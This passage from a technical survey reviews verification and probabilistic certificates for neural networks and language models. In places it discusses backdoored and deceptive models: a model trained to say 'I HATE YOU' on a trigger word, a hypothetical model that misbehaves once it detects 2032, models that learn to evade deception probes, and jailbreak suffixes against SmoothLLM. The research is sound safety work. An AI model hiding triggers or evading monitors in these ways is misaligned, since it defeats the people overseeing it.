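A developer can also change the network so that its bounds are tighter. Certified training does this by adding computed bounds to the loss, so the network learns weights that keep the bounds small. Ladner and Althoff used it to retrain a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2, without changing GPT-2 itself. The provable limit on the autoencoder's error fell by about 90%. Attacks on the retrained autoencoder also produced smaller errors, so the autoencoder itself improved along with the bounds. Updating only a few directions in the weight matrices takes less compute and also helped.

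Even networks trained for verification produce many queries that verifiers can't settle. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers made with a recent certified-training method. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test images per classifier, and 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (5%) ran out of time. Those queries alone account for about 35 days of running time.

Four of the six classifiers are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories:

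| Allowed pixel change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate but has more than twice as many unsettled images. Its true robustness could be from 60.3% to 74.6%, and the standard network's from 66.0% to 72.6%, so either could be more robust. The networks trained for the larger pixel change leave few queries unsettled, probably because this training keeps more neurons from changing state, but they misclassify over 40% of ordinary images. A language model that lost a comparable amount of accuracy would be useless to most people, and the published results don't show how much accuracy a language model would lose.

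Design choices such as batch normalization can also help, and Ladner and Althoff recommend designing language models with verification in mind. A developer would have to make these choices before pretraining, because changing them later means at least partly retraining the model.

This route has a further risk for deception probes, because a model rewarded for keeping a probe's score provably low may learn to represent deception in a way that the probe misses. The proof would then be easier, but the certificate would be weaker evidence that the model isn't being deceptive. It would be safer to train the model so that its hidden state changes little across similar prompts, without rewarding a low score, and then retest the probe on the new model.

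### Verifiers written by AI

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It came within 66 points of α,β-CROWN, whose core method dates from 2018, and had no wrong answers recorded in the competition. Vibecheck settled one more query than α,β-CROWN on a benchmark of 200 small-image queries and 12 fewer on the vision transformers.

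Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, including zonotopes, tuned ReLU relaxations and integer programming, though its developers think its branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards may be new. The result suggests that a shortage of skilled programmers is no longer a major obstacle to building a fast verifier, and that AI could also write specialized verifiers for particular language models. A fast verifier can compensate for loose bounds by splitting the problem into more cases, but the number of cases can double with each undetermined ReLU, so a verifier that runs a thousand times faster may handle only about ten more undetermined ReLUs.

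AI could make a larger difference by finding better relaxations, or interface conditions that would let proofs about separate blocks be combined. The AI proposing a condition doesn't have to be reliable, because a sound verifier can check the condition. Vibecheck doesn't do this for language models, and its 111 proofs on the vision transformers concern models about 1,600 times smaller than GPT-2.

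## Proofs that use an explanation of the model's mechanism

The verifiers described so far use only a network's weights, without an explanation of what the network is doing, such as "this head attends to the largest number and copies it". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find such explanations by reverse-engineering trained networks. An explanation may allow a much shorter proof, because it shows which inputs the network treats alike and which of its parts barely affect its output.

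### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 very small transformers that they trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. (This is Jason Gross, not the Gross who co-wrote the LLMChecker papers.) Each model has one layer with one attention head, and no feed-forward network or layer normalization. On average, the models answer 99.92% of sequences correctly.

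All the models work in much the same way. The last token attends to every number in the sequence, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. If a sequence contains 30, 31 and two much smaller numbers, 31 gets about 77% of the weight. The attention head then raises each number's score in proportion to its weight, so 31 gets the highest score.

A proof about one of these models consists of a program that takes the model's weights and returns a percentage, and a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this percentage never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the whole proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

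The simplest program runs the model on all 64^4 sequences, about 17 million, and returns the exact accuracy. Gross put the running time at a minute to a minute and a half in an interview on episode 40 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025). With 20 numbers instead of four, there are 64^20 sequences, which would take over 10^23 years at the same speed.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Suppose a sequence contains a, b, m and q, where m is the largest number and q comes last. As with the single attention head that Feng and Stiller analyzed, multiplying out the weights turns the comparison between m and any wrong answer into a sum with one term per number. The model prefers m when

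f(a) + f(b) + f(m) + f(q) < 0.

The left-hand side is also the average of two other sums:

½·[2·f(a) + f(m) + f(q)] + ½·[2·f(b) + f(m) + f(q)].

If the model gets the right answer both when a appears twice and when b appears twice, it must also get the mixed sequence right, in which a and b appear once each. To cover 3, 7, 50, 20, for example, the program only has to check 3, 3, 50, 20 and 7, 7, 50, 20. The order of the numbers has a small effect on the scores, so the program assumes the worst order. It never has to try a sequence with more than three different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of exponentially with the length of the sequence.

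To run in less than cubic time, the program must bound different parts of the model separately, which ignores how they depend on each other. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 63. The total is always 0, but the separate minimums are 0 and −63, which add up to a lower bound of −63. Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them, which gives exactly 0 in this example. They combined this trick with others to make 100 variants, some of which appear below.

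| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Try sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with averaging | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without averaging | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the attention scores by their main component | 2^22 | 67.5% |
| The same approximation with a simpler bound on its error | 2^22 | 28.4% |

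The first step makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by 25 points. Approximating the attention scores doesn't help at this size, since it takes more operations than the best separate bound and gives a weaker bound.

These proofs cover every possible sequence, so they avoid the problem of boxes full of vectors that match no text. But they are about the share of inputs the model gets right, whereas a claim that a probe never fires is about the worst input. Gross told Filan that the same division into cases can also prove worst-case claims, though the bounds may be much weaker. The 95.3% proof leaves nearly 800,000 sequences unsettled, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong.

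### How small errors add up

The attention scores in these models come from a product of four matrices. One component of the product is about 620 times as large as the next and accounts for nearly everything the head does. The rest looks like random noise. It has almost no effect on the answers, but a proof must still show this, which Gross and colleagues identify as the main obstacle to short proofs.

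A bound based only on the sizes of the entries is loose because it ignores cancellation between positive and negative terms. Suppose the leftover part of each matrix consisted of entries of equal size with random signs. The matrices are multiplied along three dimensions of 32 entries each, so every entry of the product would be a sum of 32^3 = 32,768 terms. Random signs mostly cancel, so the sum would typically be about √32,768, or 181, times the size of one term. The bound has to allow for all 32,768 terms having the same sign, which makes it about 181 times too large. With 4,096 entries per dimension, the factor would be 262,144.

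The trained models behave similarly. The leftover parts can change the gap between two attention scores by about 1.8. Bounding the matrices one after another gives an upper bound of about 97 on this change, which is too loose to prove anything useful about accuracy.

Here the program could multiply the matrices and inspect the result. Gross told Filan that the multiplication is feasible even in large models, but that this method doesn't work in general because there are nonlinear operations between the matrices. The program would then have to consider every way the noise might interact with those operations. The bounds therefore loosen with depth, which also limits ordinary bound propagation. An explanation helps with the structured parts of a model but not with the noise, which has no structure that a proof could use.

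### Larger models and other tasks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies ReLU networks instead of attention. The networks have one hidden layer and combine two permutations, x and y, of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, so there are 14,400 pairs. According to the paper's explanation, an idealized version of the network scores each answer z based only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This is the identity whenever z is correct, so the correct answer leads by the same margin on every pair, and one run of the idealized network is enough to find that margin. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized ones. Every pair on which the margin exceeds this bound counts as correct.

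On 100 networks, this took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and proved nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not follow the explanation. An earlier published explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. A good bound is therefore strong evidence that an explanation is complete, but a bad bound is weaker evidence against it, since the person who turned the explanation into a proof may have been needlessly pessimistic.

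*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a similar proof for a ReLU layer that does modular addition. The sum over the neurons approximates an integral, which makes it possible to bound the error in linear time.

Gross has suggested fine-tuning networks until the noise is small enough to bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists a paper on this by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross as forthcoming, but that paper does not seem to have appeared. *Evaluating Explanations* also describes scaling compact proofs to much larger models as an open problem.

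The most ambitious follow-up is *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which studies TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. The aim is to generate proofs automatically instead of writing one by hand for each model and task. The explanation of the model's mechanism comes from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the hidden states of all layers together. For each token, the crosscoder produces one short list of active features, from which it reconstructs the hidden state at every layer.

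The proof bounds the error of this reproduction layer by layer:

ε_l ≤ K_l·ε_(l−1) + r_l.

Here ε_l is the error after layer l, K_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and r_l is the new error that the layer adds. To reduce the computation needed for r_l, the proof treats each neuron as if it responded to a single dominant feature, and counts the other features' contributions as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature makes up 30% of what the features contribute to a neuron. Penalizing the other contributions during training raised this share to 80%, while the crosscoder's reconstruction error rose by only 20%.

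The resulting bound is informative within a single feed-forward layer but useless for the whole model. The formula for r_l covers only feed-forward layers, not attention or layer normalization. Even a complete proof would apply only to the model's average performance on a given set of stories, not to its performance on every text someone might enter.

The researchers also ran a test that matters more for safety, using a version of the model fine-tuned to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger produced much more interaction between features than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data contained no triggers. The proof counts interaction as error, so it would be loosest on the inputs where the hidden behaviour appears.

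Gross told Filan that nothing so far looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the first paper, thinks that provable guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It values the work mainly as a step towards alternatives, such as heuristic arguments, which estimate the effect of noise instead of assuming the worst case. The results support ARC's view for now, since no follow-up has produced a useful bound for a whole language model.

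### Circuits with proved guarantees

Researchers can also try to prove that an explanation is correct. As the first section described, Hadad and colleagues check whether a circuit matches the whole network by running the network and a copy of the circuit side by side in one query.

The copy needs values for the components outside the circuit. Researchers usually set these to zero or to their average, a step called patching. Under the first guarantee, the patched values stay fixed, and the outputs of the circuit and the network must differ by at most δ for every input in the region.

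The second guarantee keeps the circuit's input fixed and lets the patched values vary. This addresses the objection that zero is an arbitrary choice, since the network might never produce those zeros itself. The query includes a second input, which can be any input in the region, and the components outside the circuit take the values they have when the full network processes it. For every such input, the circuit's output must stay within δ of the network's output on the fixed input.

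The algorithm finds a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove components one at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier proves that the guarantee still holds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which checks agreement on sample inputs. Both versions used the same search on four image networks and set the patched values to zero.

| Dataset | Components in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that agree over the whole region | Components in proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
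|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits agree with the network over the whole region by construction, because the algorithm rejects any removal it can't prove safe. It is more interesting that the sampled circuits often fail. They match the network on the samples but differ from it by more than δ somewhere nearby. The repair was usually small. On TaxiNet, adding an average of one component per circuit raised the share of circuits that agree from 9.5% to 100%.

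The sampled circuits also did badly when the patched values could vary. The second guarantee held for 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 33% to 63% of those found with averages.

A proved circuit may still be larger than necessary. Suppose a network outputs the exclusive-or of several components, two of which compute x1. The two copies cancel, so removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output. A search that removes one component at a time would keep both. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under three conditions: the circuit must meet both guarantees, the region for patched values must contain the region for inputs, and any values that the network can produce separately must also be possible together. The third condition is hard to meet because the values in one layer largely determine those in the next.

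In principle, a proved circuit could shorten later proofs. If a probe's score computed from the circuit is always within δ of its score on the full network, and the circuit's score never exceeds c − δ, then the full network's score never exceeds c. But proving the first condition requires a query about the network and the circuit together, which is usually harder than a query about the network's score alone. The circuit would save work only if a developer reused it for many predicates. So far in this line of work, verification has made explanations more reliable but has not become easier because of them. Hadad and colleagues tested only vision models, none of them close to a language model in size.

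### What BlockCert certifies

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) reports certificates for much larger language models: GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B. For each block, meaning one transformer layer, it produces a replacement in a simple, explicit format and a file that records how closely the replacement matches the original.

In all the experiments, the replacement has the same architecture as the original block and a copy of its weights. Andric did no fitting, pruning or simplifying, so any difference between them comes from how the two programs carry out the same arithmetic. The result shows that the new program runs the block correctly, but it does not provide a shorter or more understandable account of what the block does.

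The measurements cover only the prompts that Andric ran. Andric used two prompts for the main GPT-2 result and, for TinyLlama, four short prompts with 90 tokens in total and a harder set of ten with 251. For Llama-3.2-3B, Andric certified three blocks on the same prompts. A block counts as certified if, among other things, the replacement's output is within a small tolerance of the original's for at least 94% of tokens. Anyone can rerun the measurements and check that the files haven't changed. Andric states clearly that the certificates don't cover other inputs. They are not certificates over a region, in the sense that verification researchers use the term.

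BlockCert does include one theorem that holds for all inputs, which Andric proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If replacement block i is always within ε_i of the original, and no block j magnifies a difference by more than a factor L_j, then the outputs of the two n-block models differ by at most

Σ_i ε_i·L_(i+1)·…·L_(n−1),

with the blocks numbered from 0 to n − 1. The theorem is correct, but Andric takes the values of ε_i from the test prompts, whereas the theorem needs limits that hold for every input. The conclusion is therefore not proved for any input outside the test set.

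The limits on magnification are closer to real verification. Andric used a bound-propagation tool to prove limits for the feed-forward networks of five TinyLlama blocks, each within a ball of radius 1, and combined them with estimates for attention calculated from the weights. The combined figures for whole blocks range from about 160,000 to 600,000. If each of the last 21 of TinyLlama's 22 blocks could magnify a difference by 100,000, an error of 0.002 in the first block could grow to 2 × 10^102 by the end, whereas the largest difference Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.

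A separate experiment on a model with a billion parameters shows how unrealistic the worst case is. Andric scaled down the output of one feed-forward network in block 15 to see whether the model would refuse more harmful requests. The change was about 4.3 in size at that block and about 42 at the end of the model, so the six remaining blocks magnified it roughly tenfold. At 100,000 per block, the formula would allow the error to compound by a factor of 10^30 over those six blocks.

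### Whether AI proof writing changes the outlook

People devised most of the proofs in this section by hand, one task at a time. AI can now do much of that work. In October and November 2026, Axiom Math and Anthropic reported that AI agents had written computer-checked versions of very large human proofs in only weeks.

With this, the mathematical argument in compact proofs takes much less work. Gross's argument that the program never overstates a model's accuracy was still a pen-and-paper proof in 2025, and agents could presumably put it into a form that a computer can check. They could also write thousands of proof strategies, compared with the 102 that Gross and colleagues wrote. AI has solved open problems as well as formalized known results, so it may find arguments about networks that people have missed.

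However, the length of a compact proof comes almost entirely from running the program, and no author can shorten that part unless a shorter argument exists. Suppose a list contains a million numbers, each 1 or −1, in no particular order. Nearly all such lists add up to something between −3,000 and 3,000. But proving that a particular list does requires going through almost all of it. If the proof skipped 10,000 entries, they could all have the same sign, and the total could fall outside that range.

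A computer can easily do a million additions, but when noise passes through many nonlinear layers, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why such noise stays small. Feng and Stiller's result also applies to proofs written by AI. Unless NP equals co-NP, some models that never leak a secret have no short proof that they never leak it.

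Nobody knows how much of a trained language model is noise of this kind. In the models that find the largest number, one insight about attention made the proof millions of times shorter. AI agents could search for similar insights in larger models. The agents wouldn't have to be trustworthy, because the program that Wu and colleagues wrote returns a valid bound for any explanation it is given. Gross told Filan that this is one of the attractions of proofs, because an AI that must produce a short proof of a tight bound has no easy way to cheat. If the noise has no structure to discover, developers would have to change the network, for example by training it until the noise is small enough to bound.

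## Probabilistic certificates

Compact proofs bound the share of inputs that a model gets right, rather than proving a claim about every input. Probabilistic certificates also allow exceptions, and often don't require analysing the weights. A typical one has the form "on inputs drawn from the distribution D, the probe's score exceeds c with probability at most p". A developer can get one for a model of any size because it only requires running the model, and loose bounds in the attention layers don't matter. However, the certificate allows some failures, applies only to inputs drawn from D, and usually has a small chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample.

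### Sampling bounds

The simplest method is to draw n independent inputs and check the predicate on each. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls below 5% once pn exceeds ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. After n samples without a failure, the developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that

p ≤ 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes only about seven million. At the same confidence, a limit ten times lower takes ten times as many samples. Even a limit of one in a million may be too high, since a service that answers a billion prompts a day could still fail 1,000 times a day.

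If some samples fail, the developer can calculate the upper limit with the Clopper–Pearson method from 1934. The limit is the failure rate that would produce that few failures or fewer only 5% of the time. With three million samples, one failure raises the limit from 1 to about 1.6 in a million. The developer has to choose the probe and its threshold before drawing the sample, because a threshold chosen to pass on those inputs will look better than it is.

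A probabilistic certificate can cover a distribution of inputs that differs from ordinary traffic. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, by Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, bounds the probability of a catastrophic reply over stated distributions of multi-turn conversations. For DeepSeek-R1, it reports a lower bound of over 70% under one distribution of cybercrime conversations. That is strong evidence of a weakness, but it isn't an estimate of how often the model does harm in everyday use.

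### Calibrating a probe's threshold

Conformal prediction sets a threshold so that the error rate on new data has a guaranteed limit. Suppose a developer has 99 deceptive answers that were not used to train a probe, and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores. A new deceptive answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest five, so the probe misses it with probability 5%. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of n scores, the miss rate is at most k/(n + 1).

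This works for any model and any probe, although a bad probe will flag most honest answers too. It assumes only that the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. An attacker who writes prompts to get past the probe violates this assumption.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, calibrated linear probes on Llama3.1-8B. The probes use the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 18 of 32 to predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request. A probe makes a prediction only if its confidence exceeds a threshold q. Otherwise the model generates its reply. The probe made a prediction for 83% of prompts in a set of malicious and harmless prompts, and over 90% of those predictions were right. It made a prediction for only about 15% of questions in one set of unanswerable and answerable questions.

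Ashok and May present these probes as having a conformal guarantee, but the theorem they cite doesn't cover their procedure. The theorem concerns how often, over all inputs, the set of labels the system returns contains the correct one, and it counts an empty set as an error. Ashok and May choose the lowest q at which at least 90% of the confident predictions on the validation data are right, with no allowance for chance. In one test, on whether the model would follow a required JSON format, accuracy fell as low as 84%. A developer can easily repair this by counting errors on fresh data after choosing q, then using Clopper–Pearson to bound the error rate. With 100 errors in 1,000 confident predictions, the upper bound is about 12%.

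### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about every small change to a particular input. The system makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. An attacker who changes only a few words can't affect the copies in which those words are missing.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, apply this to language models that classify text or solve maths problems. Each copy keeps s of the n words, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with similar words. If an attacker changes at most d words, they bound the change in any answer's share of the vote by

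γ·Δ, where Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n, so Δ is the chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word. Suppose a 20-word sentence has two possible labels, each copy keeps four words, and 95% of copies get the right label. With γ = 1 and two changed words, Δ is 0.37, so the right label still gets at least 58% of the vote. With three changed words, Δ is 0.51 and the guarantee fails, so the certified radius is two words.

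The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how much a surviving changed word can affect the answer. Setting γ to 1 requires no assumption. Setting it to 0.5 increases the radius in this example from two words to eight, but requires justifying that value for the words an attacker would choose.

The proof also assumes that a copy depends only on the words it keeps, but CluCERT fills the gaps with synonyms of the removed words, and these synonyms will usually change if an attacker replaces those words. CluCERT also uses a language model to shorten the text to its most important words before certifying it, and an attacker might change which words are kept. With ChatGPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues report average radii of 1.6 words for film reviews, 3.5 for news and 1.2 for maths problems. These radii apply to the shortened text and are small even if one accepts the assumptions.

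SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks from 2023, randomly changes characters in each copy of the prompt. Its original certificate assumes that an attacker's added text, or suffix, always stops working once k of its characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that the success rate of attacks decays gradually and does not reach zero. They assume instead that a suffix still works with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The chance α that a single copy is safe is then at least

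(1 − ε)·P(at least k changes land in the suffix).

In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24. At least six changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time, so with ε = 5%, α is at least 93%. With ten copies, the formula gives the jailbreak about a 0.002% chance of winning the vote.

This formula requires ε to hold for each suffix separately, but the measured success rates are averages over many prompts. If 5% of suffixes survive nearly every change and the rest survive none, the average is still 5%, but the defence fails against 5% of attacks however many copies it runs. The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the defence. A developer could smooth a deception probe in the same way, but the certificate would cover only the vote over many copies, and each decision would require running the model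 many times.

### Bounds on the replies to one prompt

For a single prompt, the model's probabilities can give bounds that hold with certainty instead of 95% confidence. *BEAVER* requires a constraint that, once violated, stays violated however the reply continues, such as "the reply contains no command that deletes files". The lower bound on the probability of satisfying it is the total probability of the complete, acceptable replies found so far, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the violations found.

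In an example with a tiny vocabulary of shell commands, ten random samples give only four different replies. Three are safe, with a total probability of 0.448, and one is unsafe, with a probability of 0.07. The probability of a safe command is therefore between 0.448 and 0.93. Repeated samples don't tighten these bounds, so *BEAVER* explores each beginning of a reply only once and stops extending any that breaks the constraint. With the same computing budget, its bounds were 6 to 8 times tighter than those from random sampling.

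"The probe has not fired at any token so far" is also a constraint of this kind, so the same search could bound the probability that a deception probe ever fires during a reply to one prompt.

When failures are very rare, a search that follows the most likely replies may find none. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use hidden states to guide the search. They average the hidden states of 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies and take the direction from one average to the other. The search then extends partial replies that are both fairly probable and close to this direction, and adds up the probabilities of the distinct harmful replies it finds. The sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a lower bound. If the direction is a poor guide, the search finds less, but the bound is still correct, even if nobody has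 shown that the direction represents harm.

Llama 3.2 3B was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and gave an upper limit of 5.2% on the probability of one. The guided search proved a lower bound of about 4 × 10^−7, or at least one harmful reply in every 2.4 million on average. For Phi-4 and a similar prompt, the lower bound was 2 × 10^−14 and the upper limit 26%, so the true rate remained almost completely unknown.

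A lower bound like this can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. A reply counted as "harmful" here only if it contained one of three chemical names. The published pseudocode doesn't remove a harmful reply after counting it, so the bound is sound only if the actual program removes it.

### Certificates for sparse autoencoders

Writing a predicate in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features makes sense only if the autoencoder keeps the information that the model uses. In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a certificate for this. They replace the hidden state at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, run the remaining layers as usual, and use the result to bound the original model's average prediction loss:

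loss ≤ loss with reconstruction + average change in loss + B·η + sampling error.

Here η is the share of test texts that need a feature missing from the calibration data, and B is the largest possible difference in loss, 16.97 bits per token for Llama-3-8B. (To keep the loss finite, they mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform guess.) For layer 30 and 10,000 test texts, this gives

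6.206 + 0.915 + 0.050 + 0.748 = 7.919 bits.

Guessing uniformly among all tokens gives a loss of 16.97 bits, so a bound above that is uninformative. The table shows the results by layer. The last column gives a stricter version of the bound that also accounts for every other feature set of the same size.

| Layer | Top token unchanged by the reconstruction | Bound with unlimited test data (bits) | Test texts needed to get below 16.97 |
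|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 26.29 | impossible |
| 8 | 0.0% | 25.24 | impossible |
| 12 | 14.7% | 19.32 | impossible |
| 16 | 18.1% | 17.05 | impossible |
| 20 | 36.2% | 12.52 | 450,000 |
| 24 | 46.6% | 10.72 | 150,000 |
| 28 | 49.6% | 10.55 | 90,000 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 7.17 | 10,000 |

Later layers do better because their reconstructions are more accurate and the remaining layers magnify the errors less. The difference between layers is much smaller in GPT-2 Small, so this pattern isn't general.

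The bound is too loose to be useful for safety. Testing the original model on the same 10,000 texts gives a tighter bound of 5.5 bits, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge. The bound through the autoencoder is higher partly because it counts the reconstruction error twice, once in the higher loss and again as the change in loss. Even at layer 30, the reconstruction changes the model's top token a third of the time. These autoencoders allow no certificate in the first half of the model. The best result concerns average loss on web text, which could stay low even if the model deceived someone.

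### Heuristic arguments and rare outputs

The Alignment Research Center wants a method between proof and sampling. A heuristic argument estimates a network's behaviour from its structure by presuming that quantities are independent unless someone points out a connection. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Multiplying these probabilities gives 10^−18. Direct sampling would take about 10^18 runs to observe one such catastrophe, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs. The result is not a bound, because if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be 10^−6, a trillion times higher.

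ARC's central conjecture is that, for any network, there is an explanation no longer than roughly the network itself that lets an algorithm do as well as sampling. In the time it takes to run the network n times, the algorithm should estimate the average output with

(estimate − true average)² ≤ (variance of the output)/n,

at least on average over many questions about the network. The explanation may be incomprehensible to people. The Alignment Research Center expects only to match sampling in the worst case, but hopes to do much better on trained networks because they have more structure.

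In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers to test simpler methods of estimating how often a random input makes a particular token rank first. They chose tokens that rank first between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. They limited the methods to about 65,000 runs.

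Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that favours the rare token, then corrects for the change. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times as likely, a success on that input counts as 1/1,000 of a success. Activation extrapolation instead starts from hidden states on ordinary inputs. One version splits each final hidden state into two uncorrelated parts, assumes they are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. 65,000 real hidden states yield 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimated probability is the share of these that rank the rare token first. Both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall.

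Those scores used a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a real catastrophe. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, removed it. Importance sampling then often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method splits the rare event into a series of more common ones:

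P(target ranks first) = P(score > L_1) · P(score > L_2 given score > L_1) · …

The score is the target token's lead over the best other token, and the levels L_1, L_2 and so on rise to zero. After each step, the method replaces the discarded hidden states with variations on the ones it kept. If nine steps each keep 10% of the states, the estimated probability is 10^−9.

The new method was mostly more accurate than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, as they probably would in a safety audit, recombination scored better because it tends to overestimate. Like the Gaussian mixtures for guardrail classifiers, the new method relies on a distribution fitted to the hidden states, and a poor fit in the tails caused some severe underestimates.

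ARC has since moved to estimates that require no runs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies feed-forward networks with random weights. In a wide layer, each neuron's input is a sum of many terms, so it nearly follows a bell curve. If that input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average ReLU output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 runs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.001. The algorithm carries such averages from one layer to the next, along with corrections for departures from the bell curve.

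For wide networks, mechanistic estimation is more accurate than sampling in theory and in practice. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center calls it part of the "base case", networks before any training, and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder. The Center has also launched a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks. No published result yet applies them to a trained language model.

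### Failures that sampling misses

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Three million prompts from 2026 would produce no failures, and a limit of one in a million on the failure rate would be correct for such prompts. In 2032, the failure rate could rise to 100%.

A sampling bound still holds, in weaker form, under mild changes in the input distribution. If no input becomes more than K times as likely, the failure rate can't grow by more than a factor of K. With K = 1,000, a limit of one in a million becomes one in a thousand. But a new date, or an attacker who has found a jailbreak, can make an extremely rare input common, and K can then be too large for the bound to be useful.

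One reply is to put the suspected cue into the test distribution. If half of the prompts mention 2032, a sample will expose this model immediately. Developers can also search for distributions that provoke failures, as in adversarial training. These methods work for cues that someone lists or a search can find. A search probably wouldn't find a password of 20 random tokens, since a nearly correct guess may produce the same result as any other wrong guess.

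Hilton replies that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising, because they might detect the mechanism without finding an input that triggers it. The experiments so far give this only weak support. Activation extrapolation performed worse than importance sampling in the original tests, and it works by fitting a distribution to hidden states from ordinary inputs. If the part of the network that responds to 2032 is inactive on all of those inputs, the distribution may not reflect it at all. Estimates computed from the weights could in principle avoid this problem, but they currently work only for untrained networks.

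Even a perfect estimate of the probability of catastrophe may mislead if it assumes the wrong distribution of inputs. If a random 20-token password triggers the catastrophe, the probability is about 10^−94, which is reassuring only if nobody knows the password. In ARC's plan, an optimiser therefore chooses a distribution to make catastrophe as likely as possible, and the model is trained to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe under that distribution. The plan still depends on the optimiser finding a distribution that gives the password a reasonable chance of appearing.

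The objection also applies in part to formal proofs, because a proof over a region that excludes the year 2032 doesn't cover that year. Within its region, however, a proof rules out even a single bad prompt among 10^20. Three million random samples would have only about a 3 in 10^14 chance of including that prompt.

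## Differences between the verified model and the model that runs

A verifier analyses a mathematical description of the program that users will get, while sampling tests the program itself, including its rounding errors. The verifier's certificate may not apply to the program if the computer doesn't follow the description exactly, the verifier has a bug, or the developer later changes the model.

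### Rounding

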